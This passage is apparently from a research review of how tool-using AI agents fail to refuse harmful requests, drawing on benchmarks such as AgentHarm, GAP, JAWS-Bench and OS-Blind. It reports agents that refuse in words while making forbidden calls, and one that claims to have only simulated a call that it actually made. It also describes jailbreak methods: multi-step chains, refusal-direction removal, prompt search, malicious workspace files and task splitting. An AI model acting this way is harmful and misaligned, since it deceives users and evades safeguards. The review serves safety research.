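It is less clear that STAC succeeds because it spreads the harm over several steps. On 390 of the cases, Li and colleagues also tried a single message with the same final goal, which succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 95% for the chain. They conclude that spreading out the harmful intent is critical for getting past safety mechanisms. But the agents refused only 0.5% of the time in either condition, so nearly all of the failed single messages must have failed for reasons other than refusal, perhaps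 because the earlier calls had not yet set up what the last one needed. The chain could also use up to three messages for its final step, while the single-message attack had only one.

The extra steps therefore seem to have helped mainly by making the harmful action possible. Neutral wording may have been enough to avoid refusals, since the judge rated only 1% of the single messages as looking harmful.

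### Is the harm hidden, or visible and ignored?

In STAC, an agent may not refuse because it has little reason to suspect anything. That can't be the whole explanation for AgentHarm, where the request openly describes the harm. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, used AgentHarm to find out whether models with tools fail to register harm or register it and carry on. They tested eight open-weight models, keeping each original request unchanged and varying the instructions and tools around it. These are the refusal rates:

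| Model | Ordinary chat | Agent instructions, no tools | Tools visible, told to reply in prose | Told to use the tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 99.0% | 78.7% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5% | 80.6% | 64.2% | 45.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 78.0% |
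| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 92.1% | 85.7% | 67.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 79.4% |

Telling a model to behave like an agent had little effect on refusals by itself. Every model refused less often once it could see the tools, even though it was told to reply in prose, and refusals fell further when models were told to act. Refusal rates in chat were again a poor predictor of refusal rates with tools. The two Qwen3 models refused 97% of requests in chat, but when told to use the tools, the larger one refused only 30% and the smaller one 54%.

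The method for measuring refusals also changed once the tools were visible. A program looked for the calls that each task requires, whereas without tools a language model had judged the replies. Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge that this change could account for part of the gap. Some of the required calls are ordinary searches, so a model could count as complying before it had done anything harmful.

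Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate varied greatly with the test set-up. It refused 94% of the tasks in the original AgentHarm tests in 2024, but 10% in the 2026 test when told to act. In the original tests, it often struggled to write valid tool calls, so Andriushchenko and colleagues gave it a special format. The 2026 test added an explicit instruction to make the call and counted refusals differently. A refusal rate on AgentHarm is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the instructions and scoring method.

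To look for signs that the models registered the harm, Rodríguez and colleagues examined their internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes a request. They averaged the activations for harmful requests, did the same for harmless ones, and took the difference between the two averages, scaled to length one:

$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}} \rVert}$$

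A new request's harm reading is its position along this direction $d$, measured just before the model writes its first token. A direction derived from chat also worked for requests with tools. In randomly chosen pairs of one harmful and one harmless request, the harmful one had the higher reading 76% to 91% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. Directions derived from tool requests worked about as well on chat. The models therefore still had the information needed to recognise the harm when they had tools.

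Rodríguez and colleagues found the reading at which each model refused half the time. This threshold was higher with tools than in chat for all eight models. In chat, every harmful request lay above the threshold for five of the models. With tools, the threshold fell among the harmful requests, so the models tended to refuse those with the highest readings and carry out many of the others. Among the one-third of requests with the lowest readings, refusal rates in chat and with tools differed by 43 to 98 percentage points.

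On this evidence, "visible and ignored" is closer to the truth than "hidden", at least for openly harmful requests. But "ignored" is too strong, because the models still refused the requests that registered as most harmful. "Visible" also needs care, because researchers can sometimes extract information from a model's activations that the model doesn't use. The comparison also assumes that a given reading means the same thing in chat and with tools, yet the two harm directions differed considerably, with cosine similarities from 0.22 to 0.71 (1 means identical and 0 means unrelated).

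That difference may help explain why refusal training carries over poorly. In the seven models with a conventional (dense) architecture, Rodríguez and colleagues disabled the neurons that contributed most to the harm reading in each format. The reading in chat depended more on the chat neurons, and the one with tools depended more on the tool neurons. If the two formats rely on partly separate mechanisms, training in chat may strengthen only some of what a model needs when it has tools. The experiment can't show whether the separation came from safety training, tool training or an earlier stage.

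Refusals were also easier to break with tools than in chat. Rodríguez and colleagues took only requests that a model had refused in both formats and ran an automated search for changes to the prompt that would make it comply. Within 40 steps, the search broke 92% of Qwen3-32B's refusals with tools and 8% in chat. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 100% and zero. For the two Gemma-4 models, the search broke only 20% and 25% of refusals with tools and none in chat.

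Other recent work also finds that tools weaken refusals, though not always by as much. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), which uses 2,304 prompts in matched sets of three, finds that refusals in chat do not reliably carry over to tool calls. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026), which studies models that process images as well as text, finds that using tools raised the rate of failed refusals by only 3.8 points with a minimal prompt and 4.2 with a more structured one. Changing what the tools returned had no effect. The increase may be smaller because of the kind of tools used. Zooming in on an image, one of the operations in that study, doesn't carry out a harmful request, whereas AgentHarm's tools appear to do exactly what the request asks.

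Hiding the aim may still add to the effect. Both the ICML study and the AgentHarm tests by Rodríguez and colleagues included GPT-OSS-20b. Its refusals fell by 20 points when it received tools with the harmful request unchanged, and by 40 points when the request was reworded as operations. The two studies used different requests and scoring methods, so we can't confidently attribute the extra 20 points to the wording. A direct test would give the same model each AgentHarm task with tools, in both the original wording and a reworded version. It would also need to let the model reason before acting, as many current agents do, because Rodríguez and colleagues switched reasoning off wherever they could.

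## Refusing in words while making the call

An agent can refuse in words and act anyway, as the web agent that Chiang and colleagues tested sometimes did. Studies that report a refusal rate and a harm score side by side can miss this. If a model refuses in half its runs and does harm in half, it may never do both in the same run, or it may do harm every time it refuses.

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) counted how often models refuse in words while making the tool call anyway. They gave six models mock tools in six regulated fields: medicines, finance, schools, employment, law and computer infrastructure. Most requests were for something the field's rules forbid, such as patient records from a drug trial or the credentials of a live system. Some were plain, and others used familiar jailbreak tricks such as a false emergency or a claim to high office. Cartagena and Teixeira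 varied the wording, the system prompt and the monitoring, which gave 17,420 usable runs. In 3,887 of these, the user asked only for permitted data.

Cartagena and Teixeira used one program to check every tool call against rules they had fixed beforehand, and another to look for a refusal in the agent's last message. The second program counted a message as a refusal only if it contained a refusal phrase and none of the personal details they had planted in the data. An agent that declined and then printed a patient's name therefore did not count as refusing.

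One of the three system prompts was neutral, one told the model to check that an action was authorised before calling a tool, and one encouraged it to use tools. With the encouraging prompt, GPT-5.2 refused in 266 runs and made a forbidden call in 211 of them, or 79%. That share was 7.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and between 34% and 53% for the other four models. With the prompt to check authorisation, it ranged from 1% (Claude) to 31% (DeepSeek V3.2). All six models still sometimes refused while making a forbidden call, with 219 cases in total.

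The 79% comes from runs with the encouraging prompt, which gave models an unusual instruction to call the relevant tools first and respond afterwards. GPT-5.2 left its tools unused in only 2% of those runs. A model that obeyed the instruction and then thought about the request would produce roughly this pattern of a forbidden call followed by a refusal. But GPT-5.2 also did this with the other prompts. It combined a refusal with a forbidden call in 28% of all its runs with the encouraging prompt, 21% with the neutral one and 7% with the safety one.

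### Looking first and refusing afterwards

Cartagena and Teixeira describe models as refusing and acting at the same time, but their scoring can't show this because the last message comes after all the tool calls. An agent might open a file to see what it holds, find patient records and decline to pass them on. That run gets the same score as one in which the agent recognised the problem at the start and made the call anyway.

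They acknowledge this, but reply that 167 of the 219 cases with the safety prompt contain exactly one forbidden call, which they find hard to attribute to exploration. This reply is weak, because an agent that looked first would also make one call and then refuse. They also argue that the query itself is the violation, because a real database would release the records as soon as the call ran. This argument is more convincing for confidential data, though the person who asked would still not see the records in the agent's answer.

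Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, rule out the look-first explanation in a simpler setting. They gave seven open-weight models of 3 to 12 billion parameters a single tool that fetches a web page, and asked them to use a particular page for a harmful purpose. They then compared each call with what the model wrote in the same turn, before the page came back. The models wrote a refusal alongside 33.6% of the harmful calls. The share ranged from zero for Mistral-7B, which made only 23 calls, to 46.6% for Mistral-Nemo-12B.

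These models hadn't seen the page when they refused, so its contents can't have prompted the refusal. Some of them refused and then gave a harmful answer once the page arrived. Mistral-Nemo refused in words while making 46.6% of its calls, and a GPT-4o judge rated 86.8% of its answers after those same calls returned the page as harmful. It must therefore have both refused and answered harmfully in at least 33.4% of the calls (46.6 + 86.8 − 100). With a stricter definition of harm, the minimum is 24%.

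*Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026), a much larger test, found this combination less often. It gave 30 models unethical workplace requests in five languages, such as setting a recruitment filter to show only men. The requests used no jailbreak techniques beyond, at most, a sentence of social pressure. Models made a substantive call in 16,822 cases, and in 8.57% of these they made a harmful call while refusing or raising an ethical objection. That figure may be too high, because one author labelled 83 cases by hand and agreed with only two-thirds of the judge's verdicts of this kind.

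These percentages have different denominators. The 79% for GPT-5.2 is the share of refusals that came with a forbidden call, whereas Nawal and Bonás report the share of calls that came with a refusal. GPT-5.2's result looks less exceptional when calculated their way. With the encouraging prompt, 84% of its runs contained a forbidden call and 28% contained both a forbidden call and a refusal, so about a third of the runs with a forbidden call ended in a refusal. That is close to the average for the small models that Nawal and colleagues tested. The share for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was roughly 15%.

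### Models that leave the tools alone

With the neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no forbidden call in 80% of its runs, compared with 33% or less for every other model. Most of that lead comes from runs in which Claude made no calls at all.

| Model (neutral prompt) | No forbidden call, all runs | No tool call of any kind | No forbidden call, among runs with a call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 74% | 24% |
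| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 22% | 11% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 21% | 15% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 19% | 14% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 14% | 11% |

The six models were safe only 11% to 24% of the time when they made at least one tool call. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude's advantage comes mainly from avoiding tool calls, and that its judgement about which calls to make is little better than the other models'.

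I think that undersells Claude, and it is worth seeing why.

 

When a request is forbidden, a model refuses by not calling the tools. In four of the six fields, any call to a data-access tool counted as forbidden, so a model that had started calling tools had few ways left to be safe. Analyzing only the runs with a tool call therefore excludes most of the successful refusals.

Permitted requests are a better way to tell caution from a general reluctance to use tools. Claude broke no rule in any of its 648 runs with permitted requests, but a model that did nothing would score the same. *Behavior Beyond Text*, by Ekagra Gupta and colleagues, reports how often five open-weight models called tools on harmless requests as well as harmful ones. One of them, Command R 7B, called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls broke a rule. It also called a tool on only 40% of harmless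 requests, compared with 83% for Llama-3.1-70B, so some of its apparent safety came from a general reluctance to use tools.

DeepSeek V3.2's results show how much the score can change with how often a model calls tools. With the prompt that encouraged tool use, the model's share of runs without a forbidden call rose from 21% to 50%. But DeepSeek made fewer calls with that prompt, for reasons Cartagena and Teixeira could not explain, and the share of runs with no calls at all rose from 7% to 35%. Among runs with at least one call, the share without a forbidden call rose only from 14% to 22%.

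### Naming the risk and going ahead

Some models stated the danger in their reasoning before they made the call. Cartagena and Teixeira used a keyword program to sort 4,972 runs that contained forbidden calls. It classified 222 of Claude's 254 such runs (87%) as cases where the model acknowledged the risk and then acted.

In one run, the user asked Claude to play a character who ignores security policies. In its reasoning, Claude identified this as a jailbreak and committed to proper security practice, but then decided to use the tools anyway and "let the access controls handle whether the user has permission". It requested four production secrets, including a database password. The requests failed because that run had blocking switched on, but they would have succeeded in the runs without it.

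Claude's reasoning had some basis. The system prompt in every run told the model what to do if a tool call was denied, which implies that something outside the model checks permissions. Many real systems do check them. But a model that reasons this way leaves the decision to the access controls, and the unmonitored runs had none.

GPT-5.2 behaved differently. In 432 of its 900 runs with forbidden calls, the program found refusals or disclaimers alongside the call. In some, the message to the user had placeholders in place of sensitive details, but the tool call contained the real values. Looking at the data first and refusing later can't explain these runs, because the model had already seen the data and was passing it on.

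The proportions are rough, since nobody checked the keyword program's classifications against those of human readers. The program put 99% of the legal runs in the group that acknowledged a risk, perhaps because words such as "privilege" and "confidentiality" are risk terms but also ordinary legal vocabulary.

*SEAM* (2026) measures the same disconnect more directly, in agents that operate a computer through its screen. It showed each model the pages from a task and asked it separately whether to continue or stop. When they acted on those pages, the agents carried out 18% to 51% of the harms, although they had answered "stop" to 81% to 89% of the ones they carried out. Agents that acted without a reasoning step had a different problem. In 98.8% of their harmful runs, they never mentioned the fact that made the action harmful.

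### What a model can know about permission

Most forbidden calls in the GAP test are attempts to read data that the user may have no right to see. A payroll manager is allowed to open a salary file, but a colleague without that permission could type the same request. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues from this that training cannot make a model's actions safe, because the text the model reads doesn't include the user's intent or authority.

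The argument is strong when a user claims to be a senior partner or a regulator, since the model can't verify the claim. It is weaker when the request itself reveals the problem, for instance by asking for records without the usual access request, because the model can recognize that without verifying the user's identity.

It does mean that the GAP results are good evidence about unauthorised access to data but much weaker evidence about agents that write phishing emails or weapon instructions. The web requests Nawal and colleagues used are closer to the second kind of harm, although the call itself only fetches a page.

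The tools were also simulated and returned invented data to anyone, with no login or limits, so the test measures what models attempt. Cartagena and Teixeira treat their results from runs without blocking as an upper bound on what a model would attempt with no external constraints.

### Conditioned divergence

*Behavior Beyond Text* examines what happens when a request that a model refuses in ordinary chat is made with tools present. Each of its 384 harmful cases has a chat version, a version with tools and a version that adds pressure or jailbreak wording. The tools are for finance, healthcare, education and law. Twenty fixed rules define which calls are forbidden, such as those that request protected health data or leave out a required approval.

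Conditioned divergence is the share of chat refusals that turn into forbidden calls. Let $T_R$ be the set of cases whose chat version the model refused, and let $m$ be one of the two versions with tools. Then

$$\Delta_m = \frac{\left|\{t \in T_R : \text{the model makes a forbidden call in version } m \text{ of } t\}\right|}{|T_R|}$$

Qwen3-14B refused 75.3% of the 384 chat requests, or about 289. With tools and no added pressure, it made a forbidden call in about 150 of those 289 cases, a conditioned divergence of 52%. Adding pressure raised this to 66%.

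Conditioned divergence takes the refusal and the call from separate runs, so it measures whether a refusal in chat carries over to tool use. It doesn't measure how often a model refuses and makes the call in the same reply, which is what the GAP score is meant to measure.

A 52% divergence is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the model made forbidden calls in cases where it had *complied* in chat. That rate follows from the published figures:

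| Model | Refused in chat, of 384 | Forbidden call after a chat refusal (conditioned divergence) | Forbidden call after chat compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 289 | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 167 | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 292 | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 243 | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 256 | 10% | 14% |

All five models made fewer forbidden calls when they had refused in chat. Llama-3.1-70B made them half as often, so its refusals partly carried over to tool use. Qwen3-14B's refusals in chat barely predicted what it would do with tools.

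The wording of the requests changed along with the tools. The chat versions don't mention tools, while the tool versions ask the model to use a specific one, and Gupta and colleagues say they can't attribute the effect to tool access alone. Rodríguez and colleagues kept each request unchanged, and refusals still fell once the tools were visible. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) also used identical prompts and rules with and without tools. The two models it tested always followed the rules in text but broke them in up to 85% of cases with tools. Part of that difference may arise because a model without tools has fewer ways to break a rule about actions.

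Cartagena and Teixeira also tested wording by comparing requests that named a tool with requests that described only the goal. Naming the tool made a significant difference only for GPT-5.2, whose share of safe runs was 10 points lower when the tool was named. Together, these results make it unlikely that wording explains the whole divergence, but the exact percentages in the table reflect the combined effect of tools and wording.

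A few runs in *Behavior Beyond Text* contain a refusal and a call in the same reply. In one, Gemma-3-27B wrote that it could not quietly pull a patient's record and asked for the patient's number, but the log shows a call for the full record with a made-up number. In another, Gemma refused to open a privileged legal file, offered to demonstrate how it would use the tool, and claimed that it had only simulated the call, but the log contains a real one. Gemma may have written the call as an illustration, which the software then treated as an instruction. Gupta and colleagues recorded the calls without running them, but an application that ran every call it received would have opened the file.

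### The refusal direction

How models represent refusal internally may partly explain this. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They took the difference between each model's average activations on 128 harmful requests and on 128 harmless ones, a method Rodríguez and colleagues later used for their harm reading. This gave one candidate direction for each layer and token position. They kept the candidate that best controlled refusals while changing other behaviour least.

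When Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from a model's activations, the model largely stopped refusing harmful requests. Adding it made models refuse harmless requests, and one declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

Researchers can make such changes with one formula. If $x$ is an activation and $\hat{r}$ is the refusal direction scaled to length one, then $\hat{r} \cdot x$ is the strength of the refusal signal in $x$. To set the signal to a chosen value $s$ and leave everything else alone, they replace $x$ with

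$$x' = x + (s - \hat{r} \cdot x)\,\hat{r}$$

Setting $s$ to zero removes the signal. Activation patching instead replaces $s$ with its value from the matching chat request, which restores the signal the model had in chat.

Gupta and colleagues looked for the direction in five later models and only partly reproduced the 2024 result. Removing it lowered refusals in chat for Command R 7B (from 68% to 33%), Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-70B. But it raised them from 78% to 94% for Qwen3-14B, and a modified version of the removal raised them from 66% to 100% for Gemma-3-27B. In those two models the direction separates harmful requests from harmless ones, but evidently doesn't control refusal in a simple way. The different results may be partly due to how the direction was selected. Arditi and colleagues chose the candidate that worked best when they intervened on it, whereas Gupta and colleagues chose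 the layer with the widest gap between harmful and harmless requests.

### What happens to the signal when tools are present

In four of the five models, the refusal signal was weaker with tools than in chat. In all five, runs with a forbidden call tended to have a weaker signal than runs without one. Gupta and colleagues measure this with the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a random run with a forbidden call has a weaker signal than a random run without one. Rodríguez and colleagues made the same kind of paired comparison. The AUC was between 0.76 and 0.86 for the five models.

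The researchers tested whether the weaker signal causes forbidden calls by restoring it to its chat level in 300 harmful requests per model and counting how many forbidden calls disappeared.

| Model | Signal weaker with tools | AUC | Forbidden calls that disappeared | Replaced by a safe call | Replaced by no call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | yes | 0.79 | 90% | 3% | 87% |
| Command R 7B | yes | 0.77 | 34% | 6% | 29% |
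| Qwen3-14B | yes | 0.81 | 24% | 9% | 15% |
| Mistral-7B | yes | 0.76 | 20% | 6% | 13% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | no | 0.86 | 13% | 3% | 9% |

Gemma's 90% is by far the largest effect, but it is based on only about 39 forbidden calls. The other four models still made at least two-thirds of their forbidden calls. Where restoring the signal worked, the model usually made no call, and 80% to 96% of the remaining calls were still forbidden. The signal seems to affect whether a model makes a call more than which call it makes.

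A high AUC doesn't show that a signal has much effect on a model's behavior. Llama-3.1-70B's signal predicted forbidden calls better than any other model's, yet it didn't weaken with tools, and restoring it to the chat level had the smallest effect of any model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on model internals, draws a similar distinction between measuring a refusal signal, which helps to locate it, and changing it, which tests whether it has an effect. The review adds that even a successful change doesn't reveal the whole mechanism.

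Gupta and colleagues also tried strengthening the signal beyond its level in chat. In Mistral-7B, a small increase reduced the share of harmful requests that led to forbidden calls from 27% to 17% and left harmless tool use unchanged. A larger increase removed nearly all forbidden calls, but also about 90% of harmless ones. Qwen3-14B began to produce garbled text before it stopped making forbidden calls.

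In a related experiment on their page-fetching models, Nawal and colleagues derived a refusal direction from runs without the tool. They changed activations along it at the point where the model decides whether to call, then subtracted the effect of an equally large change in a random direction. The call rate fell by 71 points in Mistral-Nemo-12B, 33 in Hermes-3-8B and 6 in Llama-3.1-8B, but rose by 12 in Qwen2.5-7B. The other three models gave no usable comparison, in two cases because the random change had already pushed the call rate to its limit. The size of the change was chosen separately for each model, so the figures can't be used to rank the models, but the opposite signs are evidence against a single refusal mechanism that works the same way in every model.

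*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) suggests why restoring a refusal signal tends to stop calls without improving them. It identifies a separate internal direction for whether to call a tool. Once the prompt has given a model tools and a task, calling is the default, and other features can suppress it. A stronger refusal signal might also suppress calls, while having little influence over the arguments of the calls the model still makes, but none of these studies tested that link.

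### Why refusal training might miss the call

Cartagena and Teixeira, like Wu and colleagues before them, suspect that safety training has mostly affected chat text. They add that writing text and choosing tool calls may be partly separate processes. GPT-5.2's behavior fits this well, because the model replaced sensitive details with placeholders in its message but exposed them in its tool-call arguments.

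What a model says and which tool calls it makes can't be completely separate, because tool calls also respond to safety instructions. The safety prompt increased the share of runs without a forbidden call for all six models, including from 31% to 73% for GPT-5.2. The models that Nawal and colleagues tested fetched the page for 95% to 100% of requests to summarise it, but for 8% to 90% when the request was harmful. Replacing the harmful action in a request with a neutral one changed the call rate by 19 points on average, compared with 8 for replacing the harmful topic. Training on written refusals alone also reduced harmful calls in some of these models.

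An older finding offers a more specific account. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argued that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply. They took 330 harmful requests with harmful answers and compared a safety-trained model with its untrained base version at each token $k$ of the answer:

$$D_k = \sum_{v} p_{\text{trained}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \, \log \frac{p_{\text{trained}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{p_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

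Here $x$ is the request, $y_{<k}$ is the answer so far, and $v$ runs over every possible next token. $D_k$ is zero when the two models make identical predictions. For the Llama and Gemma models of the time, $D_k$ was large over the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. The trained models almost never produced harmful content on their own, but did so more than half the time when Qi and colleagues supplied the first few tokens of a harmful answer.

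If training has mostly taught a model to open with "I cannot", a reply that opens with a structured tool call may skip the part that training changed. Forced calls are the extreme case, because the provider writes the opening. Gupta and colleagues consider their results consistent with this explanation, but they didn't compare trained and base models token by token through a tool call.

Shallow safety training explains a forbidden call made without text better than one made alongside a refusal. Qi and colleagues found that starting the base Llama-2-7B's answers with an apology and a refusal cut its harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1%, even though the model had no safety training. This is presumably because people who refuse something in writing seldom go on to provide it. Gemma-3-27B's written replies also opened with refusals, but it made the forbidden calls anyway. Ordinary writing contains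 many examples of refusals that continue in prose and very few of a refusal followed by a decision about a tool call, so a model may have learned to keep refusing in prose without learning to withhold the call.

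## Files that carry the harmful part of a request

A user can put the harmful part of a request in a file instead of the message. Suppose a user asks the office agent to "please finish the letter in my folder", and the letter is a half-written threat to a former colleague. The message alone gives the agent no reason to refuse, and by the time the agent sees the threat, matching the letter's style and filling in the missing text looks like ordinary editing.

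Any of these changes could weaken refusals, and most experiments combine several. Much of the evidence comes from coding agents, because programmers routinely ask them to complete or repair code that someone else started.

### Completing malicious code

Saha, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Code*, tested coding agents with JAWS-Bench, a collection of requests for malicious programs in three settings. In the first, which has 182 tasks, the workspace (the folder the agent works in) is empty, and the agent is asked in writing to create a program from scratch. In the second, which has 100 tasks, the workspace holds one unfinished malicious file. In the third, which has 180 tasks, it holds a malicious project of several files with the body of one function missing. The attacker can't change the model or its tools, and can only write a message and choose what is in the workspace, as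 an ordinary user of a coding agent can.

Each task gets four scores, and each score after the first counts only the runs that passed the previous one. A language model decides whether the agent complied and whether the result is harmful. Software then checks the code for syntax errors, and a separate agent runs it in an isolated environment to see whether it finishes without an error.

| Average of six models | Empty workspace | One file | Several files |
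|---|---|---|---|
| Agent complied | 56% | 78% | 84% |
| Result was also harmful | 54% | 71% | 74% |
| Code also had no syntax errors | 50% | 26% | 60% |
| Code also ran without errors | 28% | 4% | 31% |

(Saha and colleagues give slightly different averages for the empty workspace, because they include a seventh model there that is missing from the other two settings.)

Agents complied 28 percentage points more often with several files than with an empty workspace, but the share of tasks that ended in malicious code that ran was only 3 points higher. In the empty workspace, about half of the cases where agents complied produced harmful code that ran, compared with 6% with one file and 37% with several. Counting only refusals would have made the one-file setting look far more dangerous than the empty one, although agents produced almost no working malicious code with one file.

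The averages also combine models that responded to the files in opposite ways.

| Model | Complied: empty | Complied: one file | Complied: several files | Ran: empty | Ran: one file | Ran: several files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 33% | 98% | 97% | 19% | 7% | 44% |
| o1 | 24% | 60% | 65% | 10% | 4% | 17% |
| Qwen3-235B | 51% | 98% | 89% | 34% | 8% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78% | 97% | 93% | 42% | 3% | 41% |
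| Mistral Large | 77% | 57% | 75% | 41% | 4% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74% | 56% | 85% | 23% | 0% | 20% |

The files had the largest effect on the models that refused most often without them. With the files, GPT-4.1 complied with nearly all requests, up from a third, and produced running malicious code more than twice as often. For Mistral Large, asking for the whole program worked better than using the files.

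The scoring probably explains why Mistral Large and Llama-3.1-70B appear more cautious with one file than with none. The judge counted an unfilled gap as a refusal. In about half of the one-file runs, at least one edit failed because the agent's editing tool couldn't find the text to replace, and in about 11% of runs the problem lasted until the end. Failed edits could therefore account for up to half of the 22% of runs that the judge scored as refusals. Failed edits, missing entry points and references to nonexistent code also help explain why so little of the code ran.

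The harmfulness score adds little in the two file settings, where the judge must count any completion of malicious code as harmful, even if the added lines would be harmless elsewhere. This rule is reasonable because the user ends up with the whole program, but the user also supplied nearly all of it. Someone who has every part of a computer virus except one function may not need much help with the last one, and Saha and colleagues got the projects from an openly available model with its restrictions removed. The 31% measures how often an agent will finish such a job, not how much more harm the user can do with the agent's help.

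Code that runs without errors may still fail as an attack, because the test only checked that the program finished normally. Some projects may not have run even with the original function in place, since the quality checks that Saha and colleagues describe covered the projects' structure and malicious purpose.

### How much of this is due to the file?

The wording of the requests seems to explain a large part of the difference between the settings. Of the 182 requests in the empty workspace, 80 named the malicious purpose and 102 described the same kind of behaviour without the telltale words. GPT-4.1 produced harmful code for 15% of the first group and 49% of the second. With several files in the workspace, it did so for 91% of requests, although the task also differed, because the model had to finish a function rather than write a program.

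Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Refused in Chat, Written in Code*, tested whether the location of a harmful request affects whether an agent answers it. They gave 204 harmful requests to GitHub Copilot, a coding agent built into a code editor, using four models from Anthropic and Google. In direct chat, 8 of the 816 attempts produced a harmful answer. When they put the requests in a data file and asked the agent to read and answer them, the total was again 8, with the same count for every model. When they spread the work over several ordinary-looking exchanges in a software project, all 816 attempts produced a harmful answer, as judged by two expert evaluators.

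Moving a harmful request into a file is evidently not enough to get an agent to comply. If the file contains only a harmful question, the agent still has to answer it, whereas the files in JAWS-Bench contained unfinished work. Kumar and Maple also tested newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so better refusal training may explain some of the difference. Testing these models on the unfinished projects from JAWS-Bench would help show whether it does.

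The software around the model also affected the results. Saha and colleagues sent the 80 explicit requests to seven models with and without the agent software, and the average rate of harmful results was 45% with it and 31% without. They report a 1.6-fold increase because they average the ratios for each model. In some of the logs, they found that the model refused at first, the software automatically told it to continue, and the model then produced an "educational" version that grew into a complete program. GPT-4.1's rate fell from 34% without the software to 15% with it, because the model often stopped to ask a question and nobody was there to answer. A real user would answer, so the rate in practice may be higher than 15%.

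Models may also be unusually unlikely to refuse harmful requests when coding. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) cites an unpublished benchmark by the same researchers, in which thirteen coding models refused questions about harmful topics more often than matching requests for harmful programs, by 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points. An office agent asked to finish a threatening letter might therefore refuse more often than a coding agent asked to finish a virus.

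### Warnings that come after the work has begun

An agent that accepts a harmless-looking request could still stop when it opens the file. Ding, Zhai and colleagues examined how often agents do this in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026). Their benchmark, OS-Blind, has 300 tasks for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Every instruction is harmless as written, and the harm comes from what the agent finds or from the result of the task. For example, a user might ask the agent to forward a document that turns out to contain confidential passwords.

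Ding and colleagues ran each task three times and counted the task as a failure if any run ended in harm. Claude Opus 4.5 failed on 48% of tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 73%, and six open models built for computer use on more than 90%. The failure rate dropped substantially when the researchers rewrote the tasks as openly malicious instructions. The user in OS-Blind isn't an attacker, so these are not jailbreak rates, but a malicious user could give many of the same instructions on purpose.

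When the two Claude models refused, they nearly always did so at the first step, and refusals after the fifth step were extremely rare. Ding and colleagues infer that safety training acts mainly when the model first sees a task, and that the agent then seldom reconsiders. Some of this pattern would appear even if the agent did keep reconsidering, because once a model has refused the tasks with the most obvious warnings, the remaining tasks will tend to have weaker warnings or none that the agent sees.

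The records of individual runs show both kinds of failure. In tasks where a software project contained a malicious setup script, neither Claude model opened the script before running it. Both took the instructions in the project's README, its introductory text file, as proof that the script was legitimate. In the harassment tasks, Opus read the abusive message, repeated it word for word and still forwarded it. Ding and colleagues suggest that the model treated sending the message, unlike writing it, as neutral delivery. Opus also recognised that a website was for gambling and then wrote a strategy guide for it.

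The harassment runs are closest to the half-written letter. The agent had already seen the harm, so looking more carefully wouldn't have helped. It needed a reason to treat working on someone else's harmful text as harmful in itself.

Splitting a task between models can remove all signs that it is harmful. Ding and colleagues picked 43 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had always refused on its own, but had never refused when GPT-5 planned the work and passed it subtasks. They ran these again with Sonnet alone. It did harm in 28% of the tasks when it received the user's original instruction and in 79% when it received GPT-5's subtasks joined together. When Sonnet had to work out the user's aim from the subtasks and the opening screen, then act on its own version of that aim, it did harm in 86%. The subtasks had evidently lost information that Sonnet needed to recognise the danger and couldn't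 infer.

### Files that an agent loads as instructions

Some files contain instructions for how the agent should work. Many coding agents look in the workspace for a rule file, which might list a team's coding conventions. In *Takedown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined eight widely used coding agents and found that all of them insert such files directly into the model's prompt, seven without notifying the user. Agents can also load skills, which are folders containing written instructions for a particular job and sometimes scripts.

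If the software copies such a file into the system prompt, as providers do with tool definitions, the file's text has the same authority as the developer's instructions, no matter who wrote it.

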